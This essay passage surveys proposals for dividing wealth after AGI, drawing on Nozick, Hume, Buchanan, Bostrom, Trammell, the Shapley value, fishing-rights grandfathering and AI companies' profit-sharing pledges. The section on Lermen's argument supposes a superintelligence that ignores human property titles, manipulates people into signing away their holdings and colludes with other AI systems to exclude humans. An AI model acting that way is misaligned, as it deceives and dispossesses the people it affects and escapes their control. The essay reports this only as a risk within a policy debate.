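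- **Universal basic capital:** Each person owns shares directly, receives the dividends and may be able to vote.
- **Capital with a kill switch:** Each person owns particular machines or buildings and has a device that can direct them, shut them down or even destroy them.

The order is approximate. A democratic government that uses its fund's votes aggressively may give citizens more say over companies than they would have as millions of scattered shareholders, especially shareholders without voting rights. Trammell and Ho include the kill switch mainly to show how far the idea of control could go, and they acknowledge that it would be very risky for critical infrastructure.

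The argument for control is based on the power to strike. Industrialisation brought workers together in cities and gave employers a reason to want them educated, which made it easier for them to organise. If the government ignored them, they could stop work. This may be partly why democracy and the welfare state spread. Once robots do all the work, people who live on a basic income have nothing to withhold, and the government and the robots' owners could stop paying them without losing any output. People who could switch off their own machines would regain something like the power to strike.

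Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic. Nearly every developed country has long supported large groups whose labour isn't considered very valuable, including disabled people and especially the elderly. They suggest that rich people could keep such a system going by enforcing it on one another. If one evades taxes, courts funded by the others' taxes make him pay, and each complies because the same would happen to him.

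This is real evidence, but it comes from countries where most voters still work. Pensioners are numerous and vote, and the workers who support them expect to retire. Support for severely disabled people is a better test, because many of them have little economic or political power, though they too have relatives who work and vote. Trammell and Ho also concede that an arrangement among the wealthy could break down after a shock or a renegotiation. By the same logic, everyone could rely on philanthropy, but they know of nobody who proposes that.

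A kill switch may give robot owners less power than a strike gives workers, because robots are much easier to replace. If a fifth of owners shut down their robots, output might fall by a fifth. But if the remaining robots can double their number in a year, they will replace the missing ones in about four months. Kill switches would give owners lasting power only if the switches also covered something scarce, such as energy or land, or if enough owners acted together.

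If control is so valuable, people could use a basic income to buy it. They could choose voting shares, bonds or a family farm, or trust the government and buy no capital. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the government might hand out capital anyway. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread ownership may protect everyone, including people who wouldn't have bought capital, from a few owners with armies of self-replicating drones. And some things are cheaper to do on a large scale, such as investing in private companies that don't accept small investors.

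### What each rule requires

| Rule | What the founders must measure | Form that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping existing holdings | Who holds what, with no comparison of people's lives | Existing titles and the control that comes with them |
| Paying for contributions | The resources each person added | Money or company shares |
| Correcting past injustice | The resources people lost, and what they would have now | The lost asset, or capital of equal value |
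| Equal shares | Resources | Universal basic capital, or equal payments from a fund |
| Division by need | Capabilities, or sometimes welfare | Services and income, adjusted to the person |
| Lottery | Whether claimants want the same thing, and how strong their claims are | Control of a whole asset |

A rule for dividing resources can fail if the shares take the wrong form. If everyone gets the same income from robots that one ministry controls, people can buy equal amounts this year, but the ministry decides whether they can do so next year. This is especially risky for people whose shares depend on need, because they would find it hardest to manage without the payments. Giving them control doesn't always help, since voting shares do little for someone with severe dementia, who needs reliable care and a trustee who can't steal the money.

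## Keeping existing property and borders

A founding body could confirm that people and companies keep their property and states keep their territory. Nobody would then have to compare one person's life with another's. The best arguments for this don't depend on the present distribution being good or on owners deserving what they have.

### Holdings with a fair history

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argues that we should judge a distribution by how it came about. His entitlement theory has three principles:

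1. People can acquire things that nobody owned before, within limits.
2. People can acquire things that a rightful owner freely gives or sells to them.
3. If someone got their holdings in another way, such as theft, somebody has to correct the result.

If every holding passes these tests, the distribution is just, however unequal it is.

Nozick's best-known argument starts from any distribution the reader considers fair, such as equal shares. Over a season, a million fans each drop 25 cents into a box for the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who collects $250,000. The shares are no longer equal, but the fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way. A government that wanted to restore equality would have to forbid the payments or keep taking the money back.

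Cohen answered that the payments also affect people who never bought a ticket, including children not yet born, because great wealth brings power over others. Someone who owned most of the world's robots could dominate other people's lives, which Chamberlain couldn't have done with $250,000.

The argument defends today's holdings only if people acquired and transferred them justly, and Nozick never claimed that they did. It defends whatever follows from a fair start, so it would equally protect the trades people make after an equal division.

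### Avoiding a fight

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume argues for letting people keep what they have, without appealing to how they got it. He points out that other people can take our possessions and use them, and that there is never enough for everyone, so we all gain if we leave one another's things alone. A rule that gave things to whoever deserved them most would start endless quarrels, because people disagree about merit and tend to overrate their own. People can agree much more easily that everyone keeps what they have now, and they are already attached to it.

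Borders provide some of the best evidence for this. Colonial powers drew most of Africa's borders with little regard for who lived there. The Organisation of African Unity nevertheless resolved in 1964 to keep them, because redrawing one would have invited disputes over the rest. Somalia rejected the principle and invaded Ethiopia in 1977 to claim a region where many Somalis lived. African states have fought relatively few wars with each other over territory since 1964, although many have had civil wars.

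Hume also explained when his argument fails. In a later book, he imagined creatures who live among us and can reason, but are too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently, but that they could not own property, because we would gain nothing by respecting it. People whose labour nobody needs could end up in the same position relative to the owners of a robot army.

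In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan asks what people would agree to if they started without any laws. He imagines them seizing and guarding goods until nobody would gain from more effort. Suppose A can hold 60 units and B can hold 20, while weapons and guards use up another 20. Both could gain by disarming, but A will refuse an equal split of 50 each. Buchanan argues that any agreement has to start from where people already are, though he doesn't claim that the 60 and 20 are fair.

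He also warned that legal rights are unlikely to last if they differ too much from what people could get by fighting. This is a problem for anyone who wants to freeze today's holdings, because a country with plenty of land but no advanced AI might soon own far more on paper than it could defend. The founders would have to adjust the division to suit stronger countries or find a way to protect weaker ones.

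### Letting the world buy shares

Bostrom's "open global investment" model relies on existing property law. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. In his example, a single country might own up to 20 percent. Shares could carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, depending on their class.

Bostrom thinks familiar property rights may be more reliable than a new institution. Powerful people who owned shares in the company developing AGI would have a personal reason to oppose its seizure, and rival states that owned shares might be less inclined to race. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes. The company could spread its data centres across several countries. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys, so that the data centres would stop if, say, two thirds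 of those governments withdrew their approval.

He argues that this would be fairer than a project owned by the US government. The Gini coefficient for world wealth was about 0.89 in a 2022 estimate, and stock ownership is only slightly more unequal. Both have a lower Gini coefficient than a national project shared equally among Americans only, which he puts at 0.96.

To derive that last figure, line up the world's people from the smallest share to the largest, and plot how much of the total the first 10 percent own together, then the first 20 percent, and so on. The result is called the Lorenz curve. If B is the area under it, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B. Under the national project, the curve stays at zero for the 95.8 percent of people who aren't American, then rises in a straight line to 1 over the remaining 4.2 percent. The area under it is a triangle:

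B = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021

Gini = 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958

Whenever one group shares everything equally, the coefficient is simply the fraction of people it leaves out.

But the coefficient doesn't show how much the people at the very top own. Under the national project, the best-off 1 percent of the world would own about 24 percent of the total (1/4.2). Today the richest 1 percent own almost half of all wealth. Open investment would exclude fewer people than the national project but give much more to a few. Someone who bought 1 percent of the company would own as much of it as about 3.4 million Americans combined would under the national project.

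The comparison also measures claims to profits but not votes, which the 1,000-vote shares could concentrate further. It assumes that AI companies would have roughly the same mix of owners as other companies, although founders and early investors often keep a large part of a young company. Bostrom adds that taxes on profits would spread the benefits more widely under his model, but the US government could also share the proceeds of a national project. The coefficient would be 0 if everyone on Earth had an equal stake, but Bostrom doubts that those now in power would accept a more inclusive international project, or that anyone could set one up in time.

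Protections that stop a government from seizing the company also make it harder for a founding body to redistribute the shares later. Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, but investors who bought shares because of these protections would expect governments to continue honoring them.

### Inequality when only capital earns

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel explain why fortunes haven't grown without limit so far. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate capital, each new unit earns less and workers become more valuable. Once robots can use the hammers, these diminishing returns no longer limit inequality.

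If everyone's wealth earned the same return, income in the United States would become about as unequal as wealth is now. But poorer people own few of the assets that would produce the new income. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the poorest half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which don't help make robots. Companies would earn much of the new income, and the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of publicly traded stock, while the bottom half own 1 percent.

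Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality could settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich saved more or earned higher returns, inequality would keep rising. They may well earn higher returns, since many fast-growing companies don't accept small investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today.

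Borders would matter more as well. Poor countries have been able to catch up by combining imported machines with underused workers. If workers were no longer needed, each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals might help a few countries, but foreigners own many of these resources, including about half of those in South Africa.

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a progressive tax on capital, which nearly all countries would have to adopt because investors could otherwise put new capital where taxes are lower. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, and the investor puts all new capital in the other. If capital grows by 5 percent a year, the second country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in around a decade. If capital doubles every year, this will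 take no more than a year.

The economist Brian Albrecht disputes the forecast in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He argues that wages' share of income falls to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people, or if capital keeps growing faster than labour forever. Capital can do that only if returns stay high enough to replace worn-out machines and still pay savers perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes machines obsolete sooner. If AI chips lose 30 percent of their value each year, they have to earn about 34 percent of their price annually to give an investor a 4 percent return. Capital's share might therefore stop rising at 60 or 70 percent, in which case a tax on capital would reduce investment and hurt workers.

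This is a good reason to be careful about taxing capital during the transition. It is less reassuring for a world where AI and robots do nearly all productive work, because that scenario comes close to assuming they are perfect substitutes for human workers. Even if capital's share of income stopped at 70 percent, most income would go to owners.

Astral Codex Ten gives other reasons to doubt that today's wealth ranking would last. Voters may tolerate billionaires who seem necessary for growth, but not immortal ones who do nothing. High enough taxes would eventually level their fortunes. Inequality between generations might also matter more than inequality between today's rich and poor. If investments multiplied a thousandfold in the first year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, and people born after the boom could never catch up.

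Keeping existing property wouldn't have to leave anyone poor. Bostrom points out that if one owner of 1,000 galaxies gave away 0.1 percent of them, everyone alive could have about ten solar systems. But they would all depend on that owner's generosity.

### Whether anyone would respect the titles

Simon Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* (January 2026) that a deed to a galaxy is worthless if whoever controls the galaxy ignores it. He describes property rights as entries in government databases that matter only while somebody can enforce them. The Aztecs, for example, had a great deal of gold, and the Spanish took it because they had the power to do so.

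A superintelligence with its own goals would have little reason to hand the universe to less capable beings. Even if it nominally respected contracts, it could probably persuade people to sign everything away. Several such systems might agree to respect one another's property, but they wouldn't need to include humans in the agreement. Lermen doesn't expect a well-aligned AI to protect existing fortunes either, because an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

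One commenter replies that an AI with a more modest kind of alignment might follow its developer's written instructions, which would probably tell it to obey the law and serve its users. The new economy could then grow out of the old one, partly because the people in charge would be rich and partly because nobody would have time to replace the whole system. Another commenter thinks a small committee controlling the AI would push the shareholders aside, as industrialists displaced aristocrats.

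In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi suggests giving AI systems property of their own. Assadi argues that they would then hesitate to rob humans even when it was easy, because each would fear being robbed next. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) adds that the systems would come to rely on property law and lose something extremely valuable if that law collapsed.

This argument has only limited historical support. Henry VIII confiscated England's monasteries in the 1530s, and many of the families who bought the land kept it for generations. Other owners don't necessarily panic when the victims of confiscation belong to a clearly separate group. Humans and AI systems would be easy to tell apart, so Assadi's deterrent would work best if their property were hard to separate, for example because they owned shares in the same companies.

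Lermen's argument is just as much a problem for equal shares, since somebody has to enforce those too. But it weakens one of the main reasons for keeping existing property, which is that courts and governments already protect it.

### What owners are entitled to keep

Suppose two families each have $411,000, the median price of an American house. One buys a house in Kansas City. The other buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which Trammell and Patel point out costs about the same. Decades later, robots cover Montana with solar panels and the pasture is worth a thousand times as much, though neither family did anything to cause this.

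People often defend property by saying that owners worked and saved for it, and that others will produce more if they can expect to keep what they earn. These are good reasons to let the second family keep $411,000, but they hardly apply to the other $410 million. Nozick would reply that the family doesn't need to deserve the increase, because it owned the land and would have borne the loss if the price had fallen. This is a reasonable reply to someone who wants to tax lucky investors without helping unlucky ones, but a founding body could also help the unlucky ones. A land tax like Henry George's would let the family stay while the public collected the new rent.

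"Keeping" existing property could mean keeping either one's present wealth or one's share of the total. If the economy became a thousand times larger, the founders could guarantee every owner ten times their present wealth with 1 percent of the total and divide the other 99 percent by a different rule. Hume might accept this, since nobody would lose what they have now. But under Buchanan's method, an owner who expected to become a thousand times richer and was strong enough to hold out for it could veto the plan.

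Nozick's own theory limits property rights, because he reads Locke's proviso to mean that an owner may not leave others worse off than if the thing had stayed open for everyone to use. Someone who takes the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever they like, and neither can someone whose water hole is the only one left after the others dry up.

Wages could disappear in a similar way. People without property can now live by selling their labour. If they no longer could, Nozick's proviso would seem to require owners to keep them at least as well off as they would be in a world without private property. But Nozick thinks people would be very poor in such a world, so a modest payment might be enough, even if the Gini coefficient were 0.95.

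The same test is easy to pass in space. Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a spot on Mars would own that plot, the whole planet or the entire uninhabited universe. He leaves this as an unsolved puzzle for Locke's idea that people come to own what they work on. But under Nozick's proviso, a company could claim a distant galaxy as long as nobody else could have used it. If others would have arrived later, the company would owe them compensation for what they lost.

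Cohen's main objection to Nozick's proviso is that it compares a claim with only one alternative, leaving the resource open to everyone. Suppose A and B would each get 10 units from an asteroid belt that stayed open. A claims the whole belt, manages it better and produces 30, then pays B 10 and keeps 20. B is no worse off, so the proviso allows the claim. But B could equally have claimed the belt and paid A 10, or they could have owned it together and received 15 each. Under the proviso, first arrivals could probably take much of space, but founders who can still choose joint ownership have little reason to let them.

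### Grabbing before the division

If people expect their holdings to determine their future shares, they have a reason to take more before the division. Hubinger raised this worry about AI, and economists have studied the same problem in fishing. Governments that limit catches often "grandfather" the rights, giving them to fishers in proportion to past catches. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, show that this affects how fishers behave beforehand, whereas economists usually assume that it affects only who gets rich, because fishers can trade the rights afterwards.

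A boat owner normally keeps fishing until one more ton would add nothing to profit. Suppose the government will introduce the system with probability ω, each ton caught today would then bring rights worth θ, and the owner values a future dollar at δ of a present one. The owner will keep fishing until one more ton would reduce current profit by δωθ.

For example, suppose the profit from catching *e* tons is 20*e* − *e*². The boat earns most by catching 10 tons, for a profit of 100. If each ton brings rights worth 10, the probability is 50 percent and δ is 0.8, each ton is worth an extra 4, so the boat will catch 12 tons. Its profit falls to 96, but the expected value of its future rights rises from 40 to 48. If every boat does this and the total number of rights is fixed, nobody's share grows and there are fewer fish.

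Costello and Grainger used satellite data on 4,898 vessels to simulate a future market for fishing rights on the high seas. When fishers expected grandfathering, the fish stock was 45 percent smaller, the catch was 28 percent smaller and profits were 50 percent lower than when they expected no regulation. The simulation assumes that fishers are certain the market will come. In real cases, people have also rushed to act before a rule took effect. Fishing more than doubled in one area after the announcement of a future marine reserve.

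One remedy is to base the shares on an earlier period, which Nash (2009) calls retrospective allocation. Costello and Grainger doubt that this still works, because users may already expect a market and old records may not exist. Governments also ignore the advice. The European Union, for example, announced its carbon market in 2001 and then based permits on emissions from 2001 to 2004, so companies may have had a reason to pollute more.

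Records are less of a problem when dividing property after AGI, because registers show who owned land and shares on a given day. The cutoff date is harder to choose. Some people already expect their AI stock to buy them galaxies, and a date early enough to predate those expectations would leave out much of the world's AI hardware.

The fishing result applies more to asteroids and satellite orbits, where one party's claim leaves less for the others, than to data centres, which somebody has to build and which are useful afterwards. *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management* argues that even fishing rights become more valuable when users invest and cooperate, and that grandfathering encourages them to do so. The damage in an AI race would come mainly from developers neglecting things like safety in order to build faster.

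The effect could also be much larger or smaller in AI than in fishing. Costello and Grainger's boats are each too small to affect the fish stock, and they earn their extra rights ton by ton. In AI, a few companies and two governments lead. They might hold back because their own haste could cause a disaster, but a decisive lead could win them nearly everything, which is a much stronger temptation than a few extra tons of fish. They also already race for profits and military power, so a promise to confirm their holdings might not change their behavior much.

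Costello and Grainger's preferred solution is "reverse-grandfathering", which gives more rights to boats that have caught less. In the simulation, it raised profits by 16 percent and the fish stock by 19 percent compared with no regulation. About 81 percent of the boats preferred it to having no market. The other 19 percent were the most productive, and some did better by ignoring the free rights and fishing as before.

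A founding body could similarly give larger shares of space to countries and companies that had held back on AI. But the parties with the most to lose would have the most powerful AI systems, and they might refuse. *Grandfathering* (2019) finds that grandfathering discourages early restraint but is sometimes the only mechanism possible. The founders might do better to confirm holdings on Earth and announce early that these holdings will not earn anyone a larger share of space. Companies would still have other reasons to build data centres, but if they believed the announcement, they would no longer build them to gain more of space.

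## Weighing the claims of those who built and paid for AI

The people who built and financed AI may want more than they already have. They can say that the new wealth exists because of them, and that they should get a larger share of it than other people. That could mean that they worked hard, made a difference, risked their money, or were promised a return, and these claims justify very different amounts.

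### What each claim could justify

Suppose investors put $10 billion into a company that has a 10 percent chance of building AGI. Its 1,000 employees work double hours for five years. The company succeeds, and AGI adds $100 trillion a year to world output, which is now about $120 trillion. A rival would have succeeded one year later.

Each of the 1,000 employees did the equivalent of five extra years of work. Even at $2 million per extra year, they deserve only $10 billion between them, minus any extra pay they have already had. Effort can't justify a vast fortune, because nobody can work more than a few times as many hours as an ordinary employee. Nurses and miners work hard too, so rewarding effort doesn't particularly favour people in AI.

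Risk justifies somewhat more. With a 10 percent chance of success, the investors need $100 billion from a success to break even on average. If they could have earned 10 percent a year elsewhere for five years, they need about $161 billion, and more if they dislike risk. But other people also bore risks, and unlike the investors, they didn't choose them. The investors could lose only what they had put in, while everyone else might have lost their jobs, or their lives if the AI had escaped human control. So a founding body that paid people for bearing risk would owe something to nearly everyone.

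The company's contribution could justify a far larger claim. It brought AGI forward by a year, which was worth up to $100 trillion. The figure is higher if its AI was safer than the rival's would have been, and lower if it was more dangerous. The value of its contribution is the most it could claim, because if it kept the whole $100 trillion, everyone else would be no better off than if they had waited for the rival.

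A promise entitles someone to what was promised, provided the person who made it had the right to give it. A company can promise an investor a tenth of its profits, but not a tenth of the galaxies. Some AI investors also received weaker promises than they might think. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) told buyers that the company must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI once advised its investors to view their investment in the spirit of a donation, since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

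Government promises, such as the pledge against confiscatory taxes that Bostrom proposes, constrain a founding body more. He expects an AI company's windfall profits to be a tempting political target, because the company would create few jobs and people might blame it for destroying many. If investors relied on a government's pledge, breaking it would wrong them. Courts sometimes compensate people in that position by restoring what they put in, and sometimes by paying what they expected to gain. In the example, the first approach might give the investors their $10 billion back with interest, while the second could give them trillions.

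### Why contributions don't add up

Suppose a developer and a chip maker produce 100 units together and nothing apart. If either one left, all 100 would be lost, so each has a marginal contribution of 100. They can't both receive that much, because there are only 100 units to divide.

The opposite problem arises when two developers could each have produced the 100 units alone. Removing either one would not have reduced the total, so each has a marginal contribution of 0 and neither gets any credit for the 100 units.

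The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. Then average the results over every possible order. For the developer and the chip maker, there are only two orders:

| Who joins first | Developer adds | Chip maker adds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0 | 100 |
| Chip maker | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

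The two rival developers also get 50 each, since whoever joins first adds 100 and the other adds nothing.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It pays out exactly the total, pays interchangeable contributors equally, and gives nothing to anyone who never adds anything. If the same people take part in two projects, it also pays each of them the same amount overall whether the projects are assessed together or separately.

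These conditions sound reasonable, but applying the rule requires knowing what every possible group would have produced. Ten contributors can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and thirty can form more than a billion. Somebody also has to decide who counts as one contributor. If the chip maker splits into a design company and a manufacturer, and both are necessary, each of the three companies gets a third. The chip business then receives 67 units instead of 50 without contributing anything more.

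The rule also credits a data centre's work to whoever owns it, so a founding body can't use the result to decide who should own the data centres.

### Everyone else who contributed

Chip makers and cloud companies have already negotiated their rewards. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. When it went public in November 2026, seven technology companies, five of which already sold it chips or computing capacity, bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale. Those shares carry no vote on general matters, although some of the companies have other rights under their supply contracts. Large investors will evidently accept profits without much control, so a founding body could pay contributors without giving them power over anyone else.

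Most of the people who wrote the training data never negotiated anything. Each of them is also easy to replace, so they would all get nothing if each writer's share depended on how much would be lost without that writer alone. The Shapley value gives them more, because it averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could all join. Suppose there are a million equally useful writers, and a developer needs the work of at least half of them to produce 100 units. If everyone joins in a random order, there is about a 50 percent chance that the developer joins after enough writers have and gets credit for all 100 units. Otherwise, the credit goes to the writer who completes the necessary half. On average, the developer gets about 50 units and the writers share the other 50.

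That could be a lot of money in total but little per person. Half of a trillion-dollar company, divided among 100 million writers, would come to $5,000 each. So far they have received much less. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the payment was for piracy, not the authors' contribution to the model. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales.

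Taxpayers financed much of the early research on neural networks, as well as the beginnings of the internet. They did so when success was least likely, which by the investors' own reasoning should entitle them to a high return. If a government spent $1 billion on research with a 2 percent chance of paying off, it would need $50 billion from a success to break even. Companies can answer that governments published the results for anyone to use and later collected taxes on the profits. This is a fair answer to a demand for royalties, but it doesn't show that the companies are entitled to everything they built on the research. (Some people conclude that the public should own stakes in AI companies.)

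Earlier generations contributed mathematics, electricity and language. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon guessed in 2000 that Americans, if they were generous with themselves, could claim to have earned about a fifth of their income, and he attributed the rest to living in an enormously productive society. Earlier generations can't collect their share, and nobody alive today has a much better claim to inherit it than anyone else. If the developer, the chip makers, the writers as a group and earlier generations are all necessary, the Shapley value gives each of them a quarter. Each additional necessary contributor would shrink the developer's share further.

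### How much innovators have kept

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, and consumers received most of the benefit through lower prices. In 2020 Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated that each dollar spent on innovation returned at least $4 to society, even under conservative assumptions. They measured the total benefit, so their result doesn't change Nordhaus's estimate of who received it.

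AI companies' share could be higher or lower than 2.2 percent. A single company with a lasting lead might keep much of the gain. But Bostrom points out that competition between several companies could eliminate a substantial part of their profits. In the earlier example, 2.2 percent of $100 trillion would be $2.2 trillion a year, which is 220 times the original investment.

Nordhaus's figure suggests that people will innovate even if society gets nearly all the benefit. But it is an average of a few huge fortunes and many losses, and the chance of a huge fortune may be what attracted investors. It also doesn't show what innovators deserve, since consumers got the other 98 percent because imitation was easy, not because anyone had decided that this was fair.

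### Rewarding people who made the transition safer

Someone who made AI safer may have contributed more than someone who made it arrive sooner. Hubinger's proposal to reward social value in retrospect would pay both. But the founders would have little to gain from paying, because the work would already be done. The proposal works only if people can predict today that the founders will pay anyway.

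The rule encourages reckless gambles because it rewards success without penalizing failure. Suppose a developer can release a system that has a 50 percent chance of creating 100 units of value and a 50 percent chance of destroying 300. Releasing it would destroy 100 units on average, so the developer shouldn't do it. But if the reward is 1 percent of any value created, the developer can expect to gain half a unit. A matching 1 percent penalty for value destroyed would turn this into an expected loss of one unit, but nobody could impose it if the disaster killed everyone.

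One remedy already mentioned is to reward expected value instead of results, so a developer who got lucky with this release would receive nothing. This is hard to do because a 50 percent risk may mean that a safety method works either nearly always or almost never, and nobody yet knows which. If it works, people who later understand it will conclude that the release was always safe. They would have to judge the developer by the evidence available at the time, without relying on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Relying on that estimate would reward overconfidence and lead companies to write reassuring estimates for future judges.

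Another suggestion is to start everyone with an equal share and reduce it for people who endangered others. That discourages taking risks with other people's safety, but someone who made great sacrifices to prevent a disaster would get no more than someone who did nothing. A modest bonus, under the low cap already suggested, would give people some encouragement to make such sacrifices.

The right people would also be hard to find. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and may have prevented a nuclear war. His superiors reprimanded him for his paperwork. An AI researcher who quietly talks a company out of a dangerous release might leave no record.

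### What AI companies have promised to share

AI companies can also limit their own claims in advance. Under a windfall clause, an idea from 2020, a company would commit to donating part of any extremely large profits. In one illustrative schedule, it would donate nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of any profits above 10 percent. A company whose profits equalled 20 percent of world output would donate about a third of them.

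No leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* objects that the law offers no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks its promise. A company rich enough to owe the money might also have the power to ignore a court.

OpenAI had a stricter arrangement, which from 2019 capped the returns of investors and employees. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps was to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI abolished this model when it restructured in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. All owners now hold ordinary stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes at the time of the restructuring as 26 percent for the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 27 percent for Microsoft, and 47 percent for current and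 former employees and other investors.

Suppose the caps added up to 1,000 units. If the company earned 500 for its owners, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps but gets 130 with a 26 percent stake. If the company earned 100,000, the nonprofit would have received 99,000 under the caps but now gets only 26,000. The caps were better for the nonprofit whenever the total exceeded about 1,350. The change therefore gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI is moderately successful and much less if AI takes over most of the economy.

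The foundation can also get additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so with the same number of shares it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. By November, it was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

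The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz also doubts that OpenAI would honour its promise of additional shares. OpenAI points out that its nonprofit board had independent financial advisers and that it spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring also secured investment. According to eWeek, SoftBank could otherwise have cut its contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion.

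The foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02 percent of that, though it had received its stake only in October. It has since hired more staff, and has committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society from disruption by AI (Nolan, 2025).

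Anthropic's newer plan comes closer to a windfall clause, because the public's portion can grow with the company. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent. If each increase builds on the last, 17 of them would make the company about a thousand times more valuable, and the fund could then hold 39 percent of its shares. Fortune (2026) reports that the seven co-founders have also pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth.

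However, the board can decline to add anything, and Anthropic will own the fund. Because the fund will be a limited liability company rather than a private foundation, it won't have to distribute at least 5 percent of its assets and can disclose less about what it does. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf, who considers the announcement more of an intention than an act.

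A founding body that honours promises to investors should presumably also honour promises to the public. It could, for example, consider whether to hold OpenAI's investors to the caps on returns that the first of them accepted in 2019. But if companies expect the founding body to enforce their most generous pledges, they may stop making any. To avoid this, it would have to treat companies that promised nothing at least as strictly.

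## Correcting past injustice or starting afresh

AI developers base their claims on what they did in the past, and Nozick's defence of existing property also depends on past events. But the past includes theft, conquest, slavery and colonial rule as well as honest work. Under Nozick's entitlement theory, people can sell only what is rightfully theirs. If settlers stole a farm in 1850 and every later owner paid a fair price for it, today's owner still has a defective title.

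In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes a case from New Zealand. The British bought 34 million acres, more than half the country, from the Māori tribe Ngāi Tahu for just over £14,750 and left the tribe 35,000 acres. A tribunal later found that the British had acted unconscionably.

An owner can avoid questions about past injustice by relying on Hume's argument that leaving holdings alone prevents fights. But that argument gives the owner no objection to a redistribution that would keep the peace just as well.

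### Nozick's rule of thumb

Nozick's own answer is rectification, which means correcting present holdings for the injustices that produced them. This would involve estimating what people would probably hold if the injustices had never happened and moving holdings towards that.

Nozick knew that the records needed to correct past injustices rarely exist, so in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* he considers a substitute. If victims of injustice usually end up worse off than they would have been otherwise, and the poorest group is the most likely to include victims of the worst injustices or their descendants, then a society could roughly correct past injustices by making that group as well off as possible. This rule is close to Rawls's difference principle, which Nozick otherwise rejects.

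He adds that this rule may well be implausible, and that socialism would be too severe a punishment for past sins. But he also says that nobody can use his theory to condemn a scheme of transfer payments unless rectification clearly couldn't justify it. Few countries have a history with so little injustice that this would be clear.

The rule would work less well after AGI. If wages disappeared, the worst-off group could include most of humanity, and being poor would no longer be much evidence that anyone had robbed your ancestors.

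### When circumstances change

Waldron argues that a later change in circumstances can "supersede" an injustice. He imagines several groups on a plain, each with its own waterhole. One group, the Fs, greedily forces its way into the waterhole of another, the Gs. This is unjust, and the Fs should leave. Then a drought dries up every other waterhole within reach. The Fs now have a right to share the one that is left, so justice requires the same arrangement that was unjust before the drought.

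It doesn't matter much if the Fs are stranded there only because they invaded. Their infants did nothing wrong and would die on the walk to the next waterhole.

Waldron points out that New Zealand's population is about twenty times what it was in 1840, and that farming, roads and cities have transformed what the land can support. He thinks descendants of the victims are owed apologies and at least symbolic compensation, but that returning land and political authority to their former holders would mean ignoring everything that has happened since.

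The obvious objection is that this rewards anyone who holds on to stolen land long enough. He replies that ongoing injustice should be stopped now, and that the prospect of supersession makes stopping it more urgent. But once circumstances have changed, he argues, denying people what they are now due in order to deter future thieves would be like hanging an innocent man to deter murderers.

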